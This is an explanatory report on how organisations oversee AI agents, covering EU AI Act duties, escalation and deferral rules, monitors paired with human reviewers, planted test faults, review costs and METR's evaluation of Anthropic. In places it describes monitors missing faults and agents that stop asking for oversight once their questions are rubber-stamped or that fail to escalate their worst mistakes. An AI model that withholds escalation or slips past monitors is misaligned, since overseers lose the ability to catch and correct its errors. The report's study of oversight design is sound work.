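| Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it | Provider | It requires that a person can monitor the system and intervene |
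| Article 26(2): assign oversight to competent people | Deployer | It requires people with the training, authority and support to intervene |
| Article 26(5): monitor the system's operation | Deployer | It requires monitoring, but not that a person watches every output |
| Article 72: collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Provider | No, software can do much of this |

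Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a person to watch the system. Providers must make it possible for overseers to "duly monitor" the system's operation, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The Act requires these measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, and enabling overseers to monitor a system doesn't mean they must read everything it produces.

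*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg. She reads Articles 14 and 26 as requiring someone who can intervene to oversee the system while it is in use. She notes that monitoring in general can cover every output or only a sample. On this reading, a company could let software do most of the monitoring and alert a person when necessary, but it could not just review the records afterwards if nobody could intervene while the system was running.

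The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. Two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

Article 72 obliges the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance over time, but doesn't say that a person has to do this by hand. The provider remains responsible if the analysis is poor.

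Nobody yet knows how much oversight will satisfy Article 14. Sterz and colleagues, who examined a nearly final version of the Act, criticise its list of measures for mixing concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limitations. They expect that courts will have to define effective oversight. Baum and colleagues argue that oversight in advance is compatible with Article 14, but they accept that what the article requires can only be assessed case by case, because oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

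The EDPS's recommendations, which are not a legal interpretation, come closer to requiring that a human do the monitoring. The EDPS defines oversight as active human involvement in monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene. It focuses on the period before a decision takes effect, when a person can still prevent harm. It says that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their organisation should treat the system as though it were deciding alone and provide effective oversight. Reviewers need enough time and must not fear punishment for overriding the system. The EDPS nevertheless regards human oversight as one safeguard among several, and says it does not excuse using a faulty system.

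An agent that handles claims for spoiled food is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, whose high-risk list includes insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. Software that monitors the claims handlers would generally be high-risk. The insurer's customers may have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, it often gives the person affected a right to ask a human to reconsider. The insurer then needs someone who can intervene, but only after a customer asks. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask, and that by the time they do, the decision has already harmed them.

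## How should monitoring be divided between people and machines?

European law rarely requires a person to look at every result, so organisations can largely decide what people check. It usually works best to have software examine everything and people read what it flags, as long as they read the flagged cases more carefully than they would if they read everything. Someone also has to find out what the software and the people miss. Serious misses are rare, so the practical way is to plant faults and see whether they are caught.

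### Where to put the checkpoints

An insurer can require a person to approve certain actions before the agent takes them, such as payments above $500. It can have the agent work alone but escalate any case the agent is unsure about to a handler. It can have a separate monitor flag suspicious cases for a handler to review. Or it can audit a random sample of decisions, usually after they have taken effect.

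These designs differ mainly in how they select the cases a person sees, and each method misses some cases. An approval rule covers only the dangers somebody foresaw. An overconfident agent won't escalate its worst mistakes, and a monitor can't flag a fault it doesn't recognise. A random audit has none of these weaknesses, but it covers few cases and often comes too late to prevent harm.

Organisations can combine the designs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes starting a review when the agent is about to take an action on a predefined list, when it reports uncertainty, or when the program that coordinates several agents detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. The program then pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes.

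*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule for escalation. The agent should stop and ask if

estimated chance of success < threshold, or the action is irreversible, or its cost > the agent's spending limit

In a claims office, this rule could send almost everything to a person, because a payment is hard to recover once the customer has it. The insurer can avoid this by holding payments until the evening, so they stay reversible for a few hours. The first condition depends on an accurate estimate, and agents are often far too confident.

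The rule also ignores how much a review costs and how often it works. Suppose a review costs 5 dollars, a wrong payment costs 500 dollars, and the reviewer catches 85% of wrong payments. Reviewing a payment is then worthwhile if the chance that it is wrong exceeds

5 / (0.85 × 500) ≈ 1.2%

If a mistake costs only 20 dollars, the chance of a mistake has to exceed 29% for review to be worth its cost. The threshold is higher if the reviewer catches fewer mistakes, so a checkpoint that looks cautious may cost more than it saves.

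*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists other features of a task that should affect how closely anyone monitors it, including how serious a failure would be, how uncertain the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, and how subjective success is. A task with a definite test needs little human attention, while open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or labor-intensive review. The paper proposes splitting a hard-to-verify task into smaller parts until each can be checked.

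The paper's framework classifies monitoring as continuous, periodic or triggered by an event. For the claims agent, software could log and screen every action continuously, auditors could examine a sample every month, and an escalation would bring in a handler. The framework also calls for the parties to agree, before work starts, on how often the agent reports, who may inspect its data and whether a third party does the monitoring. This matters when the agent belongs to another company, which may otherwise refuse to hand over its records after something goes wrong. The paper proposes the framework but doesn't test whether it reduces errors.

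Monitoring arrangements also differ in how closely a person follows individual decisions. The person can approve each one (in the loop), watch and step in for exceptions (on the loop), or set objectives and review overall results (over the loop). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that over-the-loop monitoring can handle large volumes, but people discover harm to individuals late.

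*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Showing that an agent is reliable takes a long record. If a reviewer finds no serious failures in 300 randomly chosen actions, she can be 95% confident only that the serious failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, she would have to find none in about 30,000. Even then, the result covers only failures that she would have noticed.

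### Learning to defer

Escalating a case to a person normally depends on whether the agent is likely to be wrong, but the person may be even more likely to be wrong about the same case. Developers can account for this through learning to defer, in which they train a system to hand a person the cases that the person is more likely than the system to get right.

Suppose an office receives 100 claims with complicated weather records and 100 with unusual receipts. The agent decides 70% of the weather claims correctly, and the handler 65%. The agent decides 90% of the receipt claims correctly, and the handler 97%.

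| Who decides | Weather claims right | Receipt claims right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides all | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Handler decides all | 65 | 97 | 162 |
| Agent passes on claims below 80% confidence | 65 | 90 | 155 |
| Agent passes on claims where the handler is better | 70 | 97 | 167 |

Even if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, the 80% threshold gives a worse result than letting either the agent or the handler decide every claim. It sends the handler the claims she judges worse than the agent does and leaves the agent the ones she judges better. If she has time for only 50 claims, the system should send her the 50 where her advantage over the agent is largest.

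To train such a system, the insurer needs past claims with the right decision, the agent's decision and the decision the handler made without seeing the agent's. It could get these from a random sample of claims that handlers decide alone, which it needs anyway to measure whether AI helps. The training data goes out of date when the agent changes. It also reflects how well handlers perform on an ordinary day, and a tired handler with a full queue may no longer judge a receipt better than the agent does.

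### When should the agent ask?

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a related problem, in which the agent and the person both decide when oversight is worthwhile. It models each step of the agent's work as a game. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. Oversight happens only if the agent asks and the person chooses to oversee. The person can't override an agent that chooses to act, because the model represents work in which forced intervention is impractical or impossible.

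In the version they test, both players receive the same score. It falls by 50 for an unsafe action, by 0.1 when the agent asks and by 0.1 when the person oversees. Suppose the agent's next action has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that oversight always prevents the harm. The average scores for this single step are:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −5 | −5.1 |
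| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

If the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.4%, the best outcome with these costs is for the agent to ask and the person to oversee.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that improves its own expected score by acting instead of asking doesn't reduce the person's. When both share one score, this is true almost by definition, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. The hard part is left to the designer, who has to specify every unsafe action in advance. The paper also shows that a weaker guarantee holds if the two sides' interests differ slightly, but it can be very weak. If each side's private interests differ from the shared score by up to 0.1 per step, and future steps count almost as much as the present one (a discount factor of 0.99), the person could lose up to 40 points.

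A further proof shows that if any safe way of playing exists, then one of the safe ways uses the least possible oversight, and neither player can improve on it alone without giving up safety. But the single step above has a second stable outcome, in which the agent acts and the person trusts. If the person never oversees, asking lowers the payoff by 0.1 and brings no benefit, and the same is true of overseeing if the agent never asks. Something similar could happen at work when an agent's questions get automatic approval. An agent that learns from this will stop asking, and its supervisor will then have less reason to look.

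In their experiments, the players learned to cooperate. In the first, an agent had learned efficient routes across a small map before the researchers put lava on them. The simulated overseer knew only which moves avoided the lava and picked one of those at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero during training, although the overseer did not know where the agent was going. This shows that an overseer who can recognise danger can prevent harm without being better at the task than the agent.

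Each player still intervened about 28% of the time at the end. At that rate, a person supervising 10,000 actions a day would receive 2,800 questions. The percentage itself doesn't carry over to most office work, which presumably involves fewer routine hazards than the map, where lava lay on the usual routes. The players also learned by making unsafe moves, which did no harm on the map but would be unacceptable when handling customers' money.

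The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which a user's instruction leaves out something important, such as which guests should get access to a smart lock. Language models played both the agent and the human, and learned to coordinate at the risky points. The simulated human doesn't get tired, and oversight in these scenarios always leads to a safe next step, whereas real supervisors catch only some faults. The experiment shows that the two roles can be learned together, but it doesn't show how well a person would do the human's job.

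This kind of oversight fails if the agent doesn't ask. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* describes the same researchers' other paper, which uses pools of human or AI supervisors to oversee AI systems that users did not build and don't fully trust.

### A monitor first, then a reviewer

An independent monitor doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to ask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 50 of them faulty, and a monitor flags 90% of the faulty actions and 2% of the sound ones. That produces 244 alarms, 45 for faulty actions and 199 for sound ones, so about 18% are real. A person who reviews the flagged actions and catches 85% of the faults among them stops about 38. A person who instead reads all 10,000 actions and catches 60% of the faults stops 30.

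Together, the monitor and the reviewer miss about 12 faults, 5 because the monitor doesn't flag them and about 7 because the reviewer overlooks them. A person who reads every action misses 20. At two minutes per action, reviewing the flagged cases takes about 8 hours, while reviewing every action takes 333 hours, a day's work for more than 40 people.

Using a monitor first stops more faults as long as

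monitor's hit rate × reviewer's hit rate on flagged cases > hit rate of someone reading everything

In this example, the monitor flags 90% of the faults and the reviewer catches 85% of those, so together they stop 76.5%, compared with 60% for a person who reads everything. Reading everything would stop more if that person caught more than 76.5% of the faults, or if the reviewer caught fewer than about 67% of the flagged ones. The monitor helps by letting people read more closely. If people were equally good at both tasks, reading everything would always stop more, because they would also see the faults the monitor missed.

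The base rate doesn't appear in this comparison, so if the hit rates stay the same, changing it never reverses the order:

| Faulty actions in 10,000 | Flagged | Share of flags that are real | Stopped with the monitor | Stopped by reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 204 | 2% | 3.8 | 3 |
| 50 | 244 | 18% | 38 | 30 |
| 500 | 640 | 70% | 383 | 300 |

But people's hit rates change with the base rate. The volunteers who searched images of baggage caught 93% of the tools when half of the images contained one. If half of the agent's actions were faulty and a person reading everything caught 93% of the faults, she would stop 4,650 of the 5,000. The monitor would pass only 4,500 of the faults to a reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer would stop fewer. An agent this bad shouldn't be in use, but a new agent might be nearly as faulty on its first day, which is a reason to read everything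 at the start.

When faults are very rare, the monitor's advantage may shrink. With only 5 faults in 10,000 actions, about one in 45 of the alarms a reviewer checks is a real fault. If this lowers the share of flagged faults she catches to 65%, she stops 2.9 faults, slightly fewer than someone who reads everything and still catches 60%. But that person would see only one fault in 2,000 actions, so they would probably catch fewer than 60% too.

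The insurer could also make the monitor more sensitive, with a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It would then flag 1,044 actions. The same reviewer would stop about 42 faults instead of 38, but the work would take 35 hours instead of 8. If the extra false alarms reduced her hit rate below 78%, she would stop fewer faults than before. Managers traditionally ask how many workers one person can supervise, and Tomašev and colleagues raise the same question for AI agents. Here, the answer depends more on the number of alarms than on the number of agents.

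Software can do some of the reviewing too. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI models as supervisors that could step in at checkpoints while another agent worked. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, improved results most, by 29 and 28 points after a penalty for interruptions. They also did the most reasoning at each checkpoint, writing roughly six to nine times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. The supervisors raised false alarms in 21 (14%) of the 149 cases in which the agent succeeded. That rate is tolerable if a false alarm only delays the agent, but it would take a lot of reviewers' time if each one went to a person.

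### Planted test cases

In the main example, 5 faults remain among the 9,756 actions that the monitor didn't flag. If an auditor reads n of these actions at random, her chance of including at least one fault is approximately

1 − (1 − n / 9,756)⁵

For a 95% chance, she has to read about 4,400 actions. If she recognises only 60% of the faults she reads, she needs about 7,300.

She could instead read 200 actions a day for a month. Those 6,000 actions would contain about three faults on average, but finding three would be consistent with the monitor missing anywhere from about one to 14 faults a day. Random audits are therefore a very slow way to measure how many rare faults a monitor misses, but they are still worthwhile because they can reveal a kind of fault nobody had thought of.

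Planting faults is a much faster way to measure the hit rate, because whoever plants them knows how many there are. With 100 planted faults, a measured hit rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The insurer should also plant faults directly among the flagged cases to test the reviewer, who never sees the faults that the monitor misses.

Airports use this method on baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software tells her it was a test, so nobody has to search the bag for it. The software also tells her when she misses one. Over many bags, the airport learns each screener's hit rate, and screeners get regular feedback on a task in which they may almost never see a real bomb.

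AI companies have also planted faults. Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands, and Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier. These tests were separate from normal work, whereas airport screeners see planted images while doing their jobs. An insurer could use the airport method by mixing wrong drafts into a handler's queue, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people who supervise agents.

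Planting test cases is harder with an AI agent than in baggage screening. A planted image is harmless, but a planted payment could reach a customer, so the software has to block it whatever the handler decides. The insurer has to exclude planted cases from its accuracy figures. It also needs new ones regularly, because handlers may come to recognise the old ones and developers may adjust a monitor until it catches them.

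The hit rate applies only to the kind of fault that was planted. A monitor that catches 95% of payments above the limit may still miss most refusals based on the wrong town. Real faults from audits and complaints are therefore a good source of new test cases.

The reviewer also needs to see enough evidence to find the fault. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if she can "independently see into the loop". So if a reviewer catches few of the planted faults, her screen may be leaving out evidence she needs.

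### What review costs

People's time can cost more than the agent they oversee. *Where AI agents pay off*, by the consultancy McKinsey, states that when an agent performs a customer service task in banking, human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running it. Tokens, which AI companies charge for, frequently account for 20 to 25%. The oversight figure is widely repeated. For example, The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* takes it from a later McKinsey report.

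McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure or how many banks it covers. The figure also leaves out fixed costs such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey describes token costs as significant for coding, which uses many more tokens. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to one kind of work.

If these estimates are about right, halving the cost of tokens would reduce the variable cost by about 11%, while halving the cost of oversight would reduce it by about 36%, so companies have a strong reason to cut review. McKinsey suggests redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person. The later report suggests checking a sample instead of every output, but cautions that in regulated banking this is also a decision about compliance and risk.

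Human review's share of the total cost rises when tokens become cheaper, even if people do the same work, so a large share doesn't show that there is too much review. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people provide oversight, yet the total cost per customer falls from $50–150 to $10–30. For this kind of task, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of the agent's runs.

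A bank needs to know what each review prevents before it decides which ones to cut. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, recommends recording where a review catches a serious problem, changes an action or only adds delay. It notes that a bank may still need a checkpoint for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene there. Reviewers who have stopped reading would also rarely intervene, so the bank should test them with planted faults before it removes the checkpoint.

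### Outside checks

A company that tests its own monitoring chooses the tests and decides what to publish. Outside evaluators can correct for this if they see the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research and development. One problem was that the report drew on a small staff survey, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like those in the survey.

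METR had far more access from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when it examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

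Access to unreleased Anthropic models raised the estimate above the 1.7 that Anthropic had published, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

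Readers can't check much of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR could disclose that this had happened, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

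The redactions also affected the forecast. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding and had changed its understanding of the possible obstacles several times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning.

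Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. The concern is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether each redaction was necessary.

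A separate arrangement from October gives six METR employees roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing what they cover. AI companies still choose their evaluators. METR takes no payment for its work, but the companies give it access and tokens to use in its research.

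Anthropic's monitoring figures don't include a miss rate, and METR's November assessment doesn't supply one because it was about the pace of development. An evaluator with this kind of access could plant harmful actions among those of the company's agents and publish the share that the monitors caught. That number would reveal little about how the company builds its models, so there would be less reason to redact it.
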